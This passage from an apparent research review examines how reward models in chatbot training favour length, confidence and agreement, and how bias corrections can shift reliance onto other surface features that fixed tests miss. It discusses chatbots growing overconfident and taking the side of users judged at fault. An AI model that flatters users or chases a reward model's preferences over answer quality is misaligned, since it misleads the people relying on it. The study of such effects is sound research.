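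The experiment doesn't establish how the overconfidence arose. Removing phrases such as "I'm not sure" saves tokens, so overconfidence could be a direct result of writing less. The chatbot could also have pursued the reward model's preference for confidence more strongly. Comparing the chatbots with one trained to write equally short answers without a reward model would help to separate these explanations. The experiment also covered only one chatbot and one reward model.

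Agreement did not change significantly in this experiment, but it can be linked to length. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the prompt and model, so a length penalty could favor them.

### What a fixed test cannot detect

A misidentified reward can pass held-out tests and still train a bad policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove a similar result for attempts to fix a reward. They construct four starting chatbots for which the same corrected reward gives identical results on a fixed set of answers, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Training on that reward removes the bias in one chatbot. In another it improves quality but introduces a different bias, in a third it introduces a different bias without improving quality,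 and in the fourth it makes the answers worse.

To distinguish these outcomes, developers need to train policies with and without the correction, then compare the quality and other surface features of their answers. The comparison can rule out substitution only among the features they measure. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported all the necessary evidence. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, including two whose problems appeared only when the team retested them.

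One of these retests shows how context can still be confused with preference even when every comparison uses a single prompt. An earlier method estimates the relation between length and reward across all prompts, then subtracts it. This reduced the average strength of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But some prompts call for longer answers and may also receive higher scores, so the overall correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. Within individual AlpacaEval prompts, all four recent reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger correlation with length than before. On math questions, the accuracy of one model's selected answers fell by 3.6 points.

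Of the five kinds of remedy, these findings count most directly against corrections inside a trained model, because these target named features. In the retest, correcting along a single direction improved results for four of five reward models and failed for the other. CIRM corrects five features at once and produced better chatbots, but Shinoda and colleagues did not report whether those chatbots became more confident or agreed more with users.

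Changes to the training data that target only some misleading features can lead the model to rely more on others. If ties differ only in length, the weight on formatting could still grow, as in the numerical example, while more varied ties would reduce the weight on both. The hotel tests were unlikely to reveal this substitution because their ties varied the misleading details together. Reweighting did have an unintended effect on safety prompts. Wang and colleagues did not train policies on the corrected rewards.

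CausalRM and Crome do not target a named surface feature, so the argument applies to them less directly. CausalRM has stronger evidence than Crome because policies trained on its rewards answered more math questions correctly. GPT-4 judged Crome's best-of-N comparison, and it may itself favor certain surface features.
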